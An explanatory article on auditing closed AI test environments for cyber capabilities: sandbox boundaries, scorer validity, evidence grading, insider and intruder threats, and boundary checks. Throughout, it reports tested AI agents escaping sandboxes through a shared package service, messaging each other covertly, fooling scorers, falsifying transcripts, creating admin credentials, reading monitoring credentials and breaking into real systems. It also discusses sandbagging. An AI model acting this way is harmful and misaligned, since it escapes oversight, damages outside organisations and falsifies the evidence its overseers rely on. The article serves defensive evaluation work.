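# Checking a closed AI test environment for hacking, insider manipulation and instrument faults

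## What a closed AI test is and what its result depends on

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release. They run the riskier tests in a closed test environment, a set of computers where they block or restrict the AI system's contact with everything outside. The system is usually an agent, an AI model that can use software tools to act over many steps. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says in an August 2026 technical report that before a release it measures the most a model can do, with the filters against high-risk cyber activity switched off. It uses the result to decide which safeguards the released version needs.

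Suppose such a test consists of 100 break-in exercises, and the result is that the model solved 60% of them. The developer decided beforehand that any model above 50% goes only to vetted customers, so the release depends on the number. For the 60% to mean what it seems to mean, quite a lot has to be true:

- The model that ran is the model up for release, with the stated tools, time limit and safeguards.
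- Every task was solvable, and solving it took the skill that the test is about.
- No answers lay within the agent's reach, inside the environment or outside it.
- The machines worked, so that no run failed for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.
- The scorer (the program, model or person that decides whether the agent solved a task) decided correctly.
- The transcript, which is the record of the model's messages, its actions and the returned results in one run, matches what happened.
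- The total includes every run that ought to count, and nobody changed a score afterwards.

The first condition alone can change a score greatly. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks, each requiring them to turn a real software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of them within two hours with the safety filters off. With the default filters on, it solved none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before its first action. The time limit also matters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in two hours and was still solving more when the researchers gave it six. *ExploitBench* (2026), a rival test, objects that *ExploitGym* ran each model through one vendor's agent software, so its scores reflect the model and that software together.

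The apparatus is everything a test result depends on apart from the tested model: the tasks, machines, scorer, monitors, records, and boundary. The boundary is the full set of controls on what may enter or leave the closed test environment.

### One run from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running such tests. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page in Inspect's documentation, shows the sequence clearly.

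Inspect first loads the task. It creates a separate sandbox (an isolated machine or a walled-off part of one), copies the task's files into it and runs any setup script. In *ExploitGym*, those files include the source code of a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw. The program runs on a second, restricted machine. That machine also holds the flag, a freshly generated secret string that the agent should be able to read only by breaking in. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers wipe and refill the environment before every trial, because agents leave things behind that the agent in the next run could find.

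Inspect then sends the task description to the model, which replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call, Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then generates its next reply. This loop repeats many times. In *ExploitGym*, successful GPT-5.5 runs averaged about 257 model calls and 50 minutes.

Even returning a command's output can distort a result. Inspect caps the output at 10 megabytes by default, and its built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of anything longer while still reporting success. An agent may then fail because it saw only part of the output, with no error message to explain the failure. That would be an instrument fault, meaning an error in the tasks, scorer, machines or settings that unintentionally distorts a result.

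When the agent submits its answer, the scorer grades it. In the simplest case, such as the capture-the-flag example in AISI's guide to Inspect, the scorer only checks whether the answer contains the right string. Other tests inspect the state of the machines. If the task was to send an email, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends checking the mail server's log rather than relying on the model's account. *ExploitGym* first checks the flag, then has a second AI agent read the transcript and judge whether the attack used the intended flaw. After scoring, the transcript is stored and becomes the main record of the run.

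### Where the model sits, and how closed "closed" is

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, August 2025) describes a design in which both the model and Inspect stay outside, and Inspect sends commands in on the model's behalf. AISI gives security as one reason, since nothing should happen inside the sandbox unless Inspect started it. AISI also wants testers to be able to swap one sandbox for another, or choose a stronger one for a more capable model, without rebuilding the rest. It acknowledges that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect from within the sandbox.

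A more general reason for keeping the controls outside is that an agent can change anything within its reach, even when it isn't trying to cheat. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents got round an experimental restriction while doing their assigned work. The experiment had shown a significant effect, which disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from a place the agents could not reach.

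Isolating the sandbox does not isolate the whole test. AISI sorts isolation into three kinds: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host computer, and control of the network. Inspect's "no network" setting is of the third kind and covers only what runs inside the container, the walled-off part of the machine. Custom tools and scorers that run in Inspect's own process can still reach the internet. A tester who supplies a custom configuration also replaces the whole automatic one, including the network block. Unless the tester adds the line that blocks the network back by hand, the test may be online while everyone believes it is offline.

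Often, though, testers leave the opening on purpose. Programs rely on packages, ready-made code downloaded from a public store, and an agent that cannot install them cannot do much realistic work. For this reason, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, left internet access on when it ran SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair old faults in public software. In a review of its own logs (November 2025), CAISI found two tasks that OpenAI's o3 had solved after looking up a later version of the code that already contained the repair.

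OpenAI called its cyber tests "highly isolated". The agents' only network access was to an internally hosted service that fetches and stores packages, which reduced direct contact with the outside and made package installation more reliable. But the service still linked the test environment to the outside, and in July 2026 agents got onto the internet through it. Because many runs share the service, it also connects agents that, OpenAI says, were meant to stay isolated from one another in most settings. Agents can learn a lot about their surroundings even from inside a sandbox. One at AISI worked out a staff member's name and the institute's cloud provider.

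The word "closed" means little without details. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) proposes that anyone claiming containment should state the configuration, the tools, the agent's privileges, its outbound access and the kind of attacker considered.

### The apparatus in eight letters

A more complete description comes from three researchers at Fujitsu Research of Europe. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, write a test environment as

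S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Their own illustration is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The table fills in the letters for the cyber test instead.

| Letter | Meaning in Singh and colleagues | In the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model with its agent software |
| E | Model of the environment | The target machines and their vulnerable programs |
| B | Boundary | Sandbox walls, network rules, tool permissions, the package service |
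| C | Inputs the tester can vary | Tasks, instructions, time limits, defences switched on or off |
| M | Measurement | Scorer, monitors, logging |
| I | Means of intervention | Stopping a run, resetting a target, withdrawing a password |
| A | Preserved evidence | Transcripts, scores, software versions, configuration files, approvals |
| R | Remaining risk | Unknown flaws in the package service, kinds of attack that no task covers |

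Singh and colleagues count the tested system among the eight, so "apparatus" in the sense used here is S without U.

Singh and colleagues require the tester to state that in sandbox S, under listed assumptions, system U showed property P over the tasks actually run, with a given uncertainty. Here P is "solved 60 of 100". The release decision depends on a different claim, which they call D, such as "this model could help a criminal break into a well-defended company". Inferring D from P is only as sound as the assumptions, which concern how faithfully the test copies the real thing, what the tasks cover, what the monitors can see, whether the boundary limits harm, whether results carry over to the target setting, and who reviews the evidence.

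### The weakest necessary evidence

How far may one go from P to D? Singh and colleagues define fifteen dimensions of evidence, among them observability, containment, reproducibility and transfer to the real world, and grade each one Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. For a given claim D, let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself sink the argument, and let e(d) be the grade of dimension d. The claim may then be no stronger than

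L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D).

If the evidence is too thin to grade a dimension at all, the dimension counts as Absent.

Suppose the cyber test's logs are complete and its runs repeatable, so both are rated Strong, but the target programs ran with their standard defences off. Transfer is then Weak for the claim about well-defended companies, which makes the claim Weak too. Running another thousand tasks of the same sort would not raise that rating. When Wang and colleagues repeated GPT-5.5's 120 successful attacks with standard defences on, 21 still worked.

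The tester can either collect the missing evidence or narrow the claim to "solved 60 of 100 tasks under these settings", which doesn't require transfer. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents with memory, illustrates both options. An audit of its first run found that agents could read files outside their task folder and could reach hidden answers, so its developers stopped using those results as positive evidence. They then rebuilt the isolation and limited their claims to what it supported. They reported that the answer files were absent from the agents' containers, that the network was not cut off, and that they had found no evidence that any agent had read a hidden file.

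Singh and colleagues present the rule as a policy for limiting what people conclude. It does not give a probability that a system is safe, and a row of Strong grades does not prove that the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The grades in their worked examples are their own judgements about hypothetical set-ups. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing Rel(D), since anyone who wants a better grade can try to leave out the dimension that would lower it. Singh and colleagues forbid that, but where no standard specifies which dimensions to include, they can only ask for a written reason. Even so, the rule prevents the mistake of letting a large amount of good evidence make up for one control that nobody checked.

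### Containment, integrity and validity

A result can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. Containment fails if an effect or communication crosses the boundary without permission, which is called a containment breach. Integrity fails if the record has been altered. Validity fails if the test does not measure what it is claimed to measure.

Singh and colleagues distinguish containment breach from evidence corruption, which is a change to the apparatus or its records that makes a result support a claim it should not support. In their notation, corruption succeeds when it raises L(D), the minimum across the necessary dimensions. Making an already strong dimension look better achieves nothing, because the minimum stays the same. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the weakest necessary dimension, and should also check that nobody has quietly dropped one. The final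 score may not reveal the corruption. *EnvOS* (2026), which audits tests of computer-using agents, describes an archived run with falsified timing, which a check of the outcome alone could miss.

A test can pass on containment and integrity but fail on validity, as happened in one CVE-Bench task. In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through one particular known flaw, and the scorer checks the server for the expected effect. In this task, the effect was that the server stopped responding. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had flooded the server with data until it went down, without touching the flaw, and the scorer counted the task as solved. The agent attacked its assigned server, so it did not need to breach containment. The transcript was also accurate, which allowed CAISI to find the case. But the score credited the agent with a skill it had not shown. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*,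 by Hamin and Edelman, reports that such solutions made up at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of the test.

Hamin and Edelman call this cheating and define it by its effect on the measurement. NIST's companion page, *Background*, adds that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. AISI's definition, which CyberScoop quotes, depends on whether the agent's action was out of scope or against the rules. Hamin and Edelman's definition is more useful for judging validity, because a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure without any misconduct. For example, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions web-browsing tests in which scores depend on how often the agent encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs.

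Validity also depends on the claim being made, which makes it the hardest of the three to settle. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 120 through the flaw it had been given and 90 through a different way in. For someone who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, 120 is the right number. Wang and colleagues use it as their main result, though they also regard the other 90 as a sign of capability. A developer deciding whether the model can break into software at all should probably look at the 210.

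## Intruders, insiders, the tested model and faults: four ways a result goes wrong

Suppose the 60% score is wrong. Someone may have broken in from outside and changed it. An employee may have changed it, or chosen which runs went into it. The model may have got hold of the answers instead of solving the tasks. Or the test itself may have been broken. The fixes for these problems have little in common, so an investigator needs to know which of the four happened before anyone runs the test again.

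An outside intruder is a person or program that has no legitimate access but enters or alters the apparatus anyway. An insider is a person who has legitimate access and may be malicious, coerced or careless. The tested model starts with the tools and accounts the test gives it. An instrument fault involves no intent.

| Source | Starting access | Possible motive | Within reach | Usual traces | Effect on the score |
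|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | None; enters through an exposed service, a stolen password or a supplier's software | Theft of the model, sabotage, a false result | At first only what faces outward; later perhaps the scorer and records | Unknown accounts, strange logins, changed settings | Up, down or none (a thief may leave it alone) |
| Insider | A real account, sometimes with the right to edit records | Pressure to release, money, grievance, espionage; none if careless | Scores, records, the choice of runs, the final report | Often few, since the actions look permitted; gaps between the report and the stored runs | Up or down |
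| Tested model | Its sandbox, tools and task accounts | A pass on the task; possibly fewer restrictions | Anything reachable from the sandbox, at times the scorer or its own transcript | Actions the task doesn't need; a transcript that disagrees with outside logs | Up by cheating, down by holding back |
| Instrument fault | Not applicable | None | Any part of the apparatus | Errors that recur on a rerun; a sudden shift after an update | Up or down |

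A model does not gain from a high score the way a company does. Its motive can come from training, which rewards agents for completing tasks and can reward the wrong way of completing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the intended tools were missing or not working, and some earned positive rewards for it. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, report that the makers of *ExploitGym* assumed from the start that models would look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them.

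In July 2026, broken tasks set off large-scale cheating in OpenAI's *ExploitGym* runs. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from these runs. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. Roughly 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and they worked together on fooling the scorer and altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to get past a transcript check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

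The traces overlap more than the table shows. On 5 July, after an outage of the package service, OpenAI found an unauthorised account, unknown repositories and changed settings. Agents under test had left these traces, which would normally lead a security team to suspect a human attacker. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from OpenAI's tests also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so to Hugging Face they were outside intruders.

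Some evidence could point to either a fault or deliberate tampering. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the wrong version of a model may run because someone misconfigured the system or swapped the model on purpose. Missing or altered records aren't necessarily signs of tampering either. *Hearsay* (2026), a comparison of programs for running agents, found that Cline and moatless-tools rewrite or delete their session records in normal operation.

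Designers of agent tests tend to guard against the model and trust the rest of the system. *BenchShield* (2026) treats the agent and any untrusted code it runs as the adversary, but trusts the host computer and its own recording software. *Avalon-M1* (2026) assumes that a model will use any capability its environment exposes, and relies on services outside the sandbox to control it. Neither assumption helps against an employee who can log in to the trusted machines. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) covers more threats but sorts them by location: inside the system, outside it, or against the evidence store. Its inside group combines agents, tools and staff, with causes ranging from malice to misconfiguration, which is too broad for someone deciding what to repair.

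### Reasons to want a lower score

With the limit for a wide release at 50%, an employee under pressure to sell the model would prefer a result of 48% to one of 60%, while a competitor might prefer 60%. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists grievance, ideology, espionage and sabotage for a foreign adversary as reasons insiders might go rogue. Ordinary commercial pressure is probably another reason insiders might manipulate test results.

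Models can underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates hiding a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from holding back on safety work, such as searching code for flaws. Hiding an ability is the kind that distorts a release test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers could then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. According to the paper, possible causes include a model holding back strategically and developers creating the habit by mistake, for example through a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill. Somebody might also have trained the model to defeat the test, in which case a person caused the false result, even though it was the model that failed the tasks.

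A very low score can sometimes reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from forensic neuropsychology. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. Someone who gets only 10 right is about 3.5 standard deviations below guessing, and almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. But small language models told to do badly mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers.

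The method would not suit break-in exercises, because an agent that guesses and an agent that doesn't try both score roughly zero. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) constructs a statistical test to tell sandbagging from incompetence by behaviour alone, but within a simple mathematical model of repeated choices under threat.

### Writing a threat down

Singh and colleagues describe a threat by six components:

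τ = (α, π, B_viol, X_target, Y_impact, V_ctrl).

The table gives their entries for an outside intruder, their class T2, and for an insider, their class T4, in plainer words.

| Component | Outside intruder (T2) | Insider (T4) |
|---|---|---|
| α: the actor's goal, knowledge and abilities | Knows the infrastructure; can steal models or data, disrupt the test or tamper with evidence | Knows the test campaign; can report selectively, alter logs, leak data or overstate a result |
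| π: the path | Public interfaces, the automated build system, the results store, the cloud service | The data store, the report, the evidence file, a submission to a regulator |
| B_viol: the boundary violated | Network, identity checks, control of the machines, access to stored results | Rules on changing records and on what a report may claim |
| X_target: the part attacked | The model, the monitors, the stored evidence | The records of what ran, the stored evidence |
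| Y_impact: the consequence | Theft, a disabled test, invalid evidence | False assurance or a privacy breach |
| V_ctrl: the control, the proof that it worked and the remaining risk | An authorised break-in test; reviews of permissions, network exposure and audit logs. Unknown vulnerabilities remain | Separate roles, unchangeable logs, lists of file fingerprints, independent review. Biased interpretation remains |

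An insider can violate T4's boundary without breaking into anything, because that boundary includes the rules about what a report may claim. V_ctrl is the component most open to wishful thinking. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the control was active during the run in question, so a successful inspection in March doesn't show that it was active in July.

Singh and colleagues give the tested model a class of its own, T1. An instrument fault does not fit their scheme because it has no actor to enter under α. They treat faults separately as threats to validity, such as a simulator update that changes the outcomes. An investigator who works only from the list of threat classes will look for a culprit and may never consider an instrument fault.

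### When a corrupted record gives false assurance

A corrupted record does not always mislead its readers. Let e(d) be the grade that dimension d deserves, and ê(d) the grade a reader infers from the corrupted record. Rel(D) is still the set of necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues say that false assurance requires both of the following:

- ê(d) > e(d) for at least one d in Rel(D)
- the minimum of ê(d) over Rel(D) > the minimum of e(d) over Rel(D)

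The second condition actually implies the first, since the minimum cannot rise unless the weakest dimension does.

Suppose the claim that the model solves fewer than half the tasks under the stated settings depends on three dimensions, observability, reproducibility and governance. Observability is Weak because a third of the transcripts are missing. Reproducibility is Strong, and governance is Moderate because a few approvals are missing. The lowest of the three ratings is Weak.

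If an employee forges the missing approvals, governance looks Strong, but the minimum rating stays Weak because observability is still Weak. If the employee invents the missing transcripts instead, observability looks Strong and the minimum rises to Moderate. If reproducibility were also Weak, the employee would have to fake evidence for both observability and reproducibility to raise the minimum.

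The grades measure the quality of the evidence, whatever the score, so the condition also covers a score that someone has lowered. If an employee deletes a dozen successful runs and the log still looks complete, readers will grade the log Strong when it deserves Weak. The formula doesn't include intent, so a logging program that silently drops entries can produce the same false assurance as a forger. An intruder who destroys all the records falls outside the condition because the grades go down, so the developer loses the test but isn't misled by it.

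### Cases that are hard to classify

The four sources are harder to tell apart when two appear in the same incident. It helps to ask who or what made the opening, and then who or what used it.

An employee who uses a shared account's password to edit a score in a system she has no permission to change is still an insider, because she has legitimate access to another part of the apparatus. If she had reused that password on an outside website, and a thief had found it there and edited the score, the thief would be an intruder who got in through her carelessness. The log would show the same account name in both cases. OpenAI had a similar problem with software, because many of its research workloads used one shared credential for the package service.

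A single breach can also involve both insiders and intruders. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used legitimate access to reach the restricted model, then let colleagues in. The worker was an insider who exceeded their permissions, and the colleagues were intruders with inside help. The case concerns access to the model, not a falsified test.

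A model may also use credentials that an intruder left behind. Something similar happened in a separate OpenAI test on 19 July 2026, except that the earlier visitors were agents. Another internal model found access material they had left and, Axios reports, used it to create a new administrator credential. The earlier visitor made the access possible, but the tested model is the source of what it did with that access. A score that depended on it does not measure the intended skill. The developer may leave the credentials in place if it blames only the model, or let the false score stand if it blames only the visitor.

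In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no internet access. They did have access because the network was set up wrongly after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's conformity with what its developers intend.

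That seems right about how the models got out, since none had to defeat a control. It is less convincing about what followed. In all four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. A newer research model, in a different exercise, stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons. Still, the wrong setting alone doesn't explain why one model continued and another stopped, so although the fault accounts for the way out, the model's behaviour accounts for part of the damage.

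An investigator who keeps the two causes apart also knows where else to look. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in one test scenario. Any other customer that had used the scenario would have needed to check its runs, whichever model it had tested.

Finally, an honest researcher runs a test ten times and reports only the best result. Every transcript is genuine. Suppose the model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. A single run then gives about 50 passes, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of ten runs averages about 58. The researcher is a careless insider, and leaving out the other nine runs is evidence corruption if the report presents 58 as a normal result. Singh and colleagues note that a report can mislead by omission even if every record it retains is authentic,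 and that honest but biased interpretation can pass technical integrity checks. The best of ten may be the right number to report when the question is the most a model can do, provided the report says there were ten runs.

### Weighing the four explanations

In this invented example, a model solves 30 of 100 tasks on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, apparently under the same settings. Chance would typically produce a difference of around 7 points, so luck is a poor explanation. This section considers four others: an intruder, an insider, the tested model and a fault. A fault that the model exploits counts under the model, so that the categories don't overlap.

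Before any checks, the investigator puts the probability of a fault at 60%, cheating by the model at 25%, an insider at 10% and an intruder at 5%. After a check, the investigator uses Bayes' rule to revise these figures. This means multiplying each one by the probability of seeing the check's result if that explanation were true, then dividing each product by the sum of all four so that the new figures add up to 100%.

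The first check is a known-answer test, a run whose correct result the staff know beforehand. They put a scripted program through the whole apparatus, and it gets exactly the score it should. If there were a fault, the investigator would expect the script to pass 40% of the time, because the fault might not affect it. If the model had cheated, the script would almost certainly still pass, say 95% of the time. An insider or intruder who had altered Tuesday's scores would probably have left the script alone, so the investigator estimates an 80% chance of a pass in each of those cases.

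Multiplying each cause's prior probability by its chance of producing a pass gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 for the fault, 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 for the model, 0.080 for the insider and 0.040 for the intruder. Dividing by their total, 0.5975, gives 40.2% for the fault and 39.7% for the model. The fault was more than twice as likely as the model before the check, and now the two are almost equally likely. Anyone who took the pass as permission to resume would be accepting a 40% chance that the test was still broken and nearly the same chance that the model had cheated.

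To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator needs a check whose result would differ sharply between them. For example, staff could use a log recorded outside the sandbox, where the model could not edit it. They would search the log of the newly solved tasks for actions that no honest solution needs, such as opening files that belong to another task. They would expect to find such actions 80% of the time if the model cheated, and 10% of the time under each of the other explanations.

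| Explanation | At the start | After the known-answer test passes | If the log then shows suspicious actions | If the log shows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument fault | 60% | 40% | 11% | 58% |
| Tested model | 25% | 40% | 84% | 13% |
| Insider | 10% | 13% | 4% | 19% |
| Outside intruder | 5% | 7% | 2% | 10% |

How much a passed check should change the probability of each explanation depends on how often the check passes when something is wrong, and real checks can do badly. In an outside challenge, the checking system in *EnvOS* counted 8 of 19 corrupted records of one type (42%) as clean. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a file check that compared a text's fingerprint with another fingerprint of the same text. Such a check passes under every explanation, so its result should not change any of the probabilities.

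A sound check may also cover only one route of attack. When *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) ran scripted attacks, locking the scoring program against changes stopped every attempt to tamper with it, but all the attempts that used leakage in training still succeeded.

Multiplying the results of two checks assumes that, under a given explanation, knowing the first result doesn't help predict the second. That assumption fails if both checks depend on a component that the culprit controls. For example, an insider who can edit the outside log may be able to make it look clean along with everything else.

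The insider remains twice as likely as the intruder throughout the example because neither check distinguishes between them. Login records might distinguish them by showing which account made the change and from which device, provided the records come from a system that neither person could edit. If the account was shared, the device may be the only clue.

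## Checking that nothing crossed the boundary

Before anyone can say who or what corrupted the 60% score, the investigator needs to know whether the environment was closed while those 100 tasks ran. It could have been open then even if it was designed to be closed and is closed today.

A crossing can go in either direction. In an exit, something inside reaches out, such as an agent contacting a website. In an entry, something outside gets in, such as a thief logging in to the scorer. An exit often leads to an entry, because the website replies, and the reply may contain the answer to the task.

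| Check | Detects | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of every reachable service | Routes for both entry and exit, but not their use | Services nobody listed; unknown flaws in the listed ones |
| Comparison of intended and actual network rules | Openings for both | Changes during the run; a mistaken intention |
| Connection attempts that ought to fail | Exit routes if made from inside, entry routes if made from outside | Every route the tester didn't try |
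| Traffic records taken outside the environment | Both | Crossings hidden in permitted traffic |
| Decoy credentials | Both, depending on where they are | Anyone who never found the decoy or left it alone |
| Search for unknown accounts and files | Mainly entry, sometimes exit | Visitors who left nothing behind |

### Routes and rules

The tester makes the inventory by listing every service the sandbox can contact, then every service those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. If anything on the list can reach the internet, the agent may be able to as well.

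Testing only direct connections would miss such a route. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting directly to the internet, and the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead elsewhere. It has since barred even indirect internet access in its high-risk tests, apart from a store of saved material that certain tests need.

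The inventory should also record what an agent can leave in each service. OpenAI's agents used the package service as a message board without exploiting any flaw, because their shared credentials let them store files there. If one agent posts an answer and another copies it, the second agent's score is as invalid as if it had found the answer online.

The tester then exports the network rules that were in force and compares them line by line with the approved rules, for both inbound and outbound traffic. This check needs one written specification that all parties have agreed to. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so each might have compared the settings with its own idea of the test and reached a different verdict.

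Rules can also change during a run. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created new public entry points in the company's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. A comparison made the day before would have missed them. The tester therefore needs to save the rules at the start, at every change and at the end. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every test leave a "receipt" of this kind. Without one, a tester who finds a wrong setting months later may be unable to tell a customer which runs it affected.

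### What OpenAI noticed before July's break-in

OpenAI had several warnings that its boundary was failing. The table follows the company's own timeline, in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a stray file to the package service, the first known case | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message there, asking for a missing file | None reported |
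| 26 May | Agents first reached outside addresses through the service | Around this time an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
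| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests that afternoon |

The alert that led to discovery came 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes after the first outside access following the rebuild, and almost 54 days after 26 May. Neither figure is exactly how long OpenAI was unaware, because some of its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May.

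The alert of 19 July did not come from any of the boundary checks in the first table. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and the company says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's announcement did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

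The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. Hugging Face's records were useful because they didn't depend on OpenAI's. An investigator who suspects that something crossed the boundary should ask the organisation it may have reached what it saw.

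Nobody put the earlier warnings together, because each had reached different people in a different form. A team noticed messages in May, on-call staff saw network scanning in June, and responders dealt with an outage in July. The staff who handled the June alert traced the scanning to agents using the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand what communication between agents meant.

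OpenAI also says this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, so it offered little help with research runs. The tests themselves probably made the problem harder to notice, because scanning a network is a normal step in a break-in exercise and an alert about it can look like a sign that the exercise is going well.

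A shared list of warnings, sorted by the service involved, might have been enough. The package service would have appeared on it in May, June and July, no matter which team made each entry.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its reasoning monitors is false. If that rule had also covered the security tool's alert of 27 June, the run would have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

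OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be right, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. It is also unclear from the claim whether the alert would have come before the first outside access on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

### Signs that something did cross

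To find out whether anything used an open route, the investigator needs traffic records made outside the environment, on equipment that the agents can't reach. If the test was meant to be fully closed, these records are easy to interpret, since any contact with an outside address is a breach. If the test includes a package service, the investigator can compare the service's outgoing traffic with a short list of the public stores it is supposed to use.

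The first outside page that OpenAI's agents reached on 8 July belonged to a public bug tracker. Comparing it with such a list would probably have exposed the breach within hours. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended that testers allow only listed destinations and route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

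A crossing can go unnoticed when the destination is permitted. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Many tests have good reason to download from PyPI, so the address alone would look harmless. An upload should look suspicious if the record distinguishes it from a download.

The amount of data transferred can also be a clue. OpenAI (2026), in a statement about outside testers, describes a test that AISI began on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI found 19 events in which agents had exceeded their permitted scope. Two of these events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

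In one of those two, the model made a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet. This gave outsiders a possible way in, although AISI found no evidence that anyone used it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring since then.

Traffic records are reliable only to the extent that they are kept separate from the agents. Less than three hours after the 19 July alert, OpenAI's agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

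Decoy credentials are fake passwords or keys that no honest task requires. The tester plants them and sets up an alert for any attempt to use them. A decoy on a machine outside the agent's permitted area can reveal that the agent got out, and one among the staff's files can reveal an intruder. The three US agencies recommend decoys, which they call "canaries", and OpenAI plans to add traps of this kind. OpenAI's agents might well have tried to use decoys, since they collected credentials wherever they could, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts that one agent found in a public dataset on 10 July.

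In a break-in exercise, the tester has to keep decoys away from the permitted targets, where agents are supposed to use any password they find. An alert from a well-placed decoy is strong evidence that an agent got out, because few innocent actions would trigger it. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that none did. Suppose the investigator puts the chance that an agent got out at 10%, and thinks an escaped agent would use the decoy 20% of the time. If there is no alert, the estimated chance of an escape falls only to 8.2%.

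Finally, the investigator lists every account and stored file and asks who created each one and why. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Unknown accounts usually suggest that someone got in from outside. Unexpected files can also be evidence that an agent got out, as with the 731-megabyte private dataset that OpenAI's agents had downloaded from outside on 12 July.

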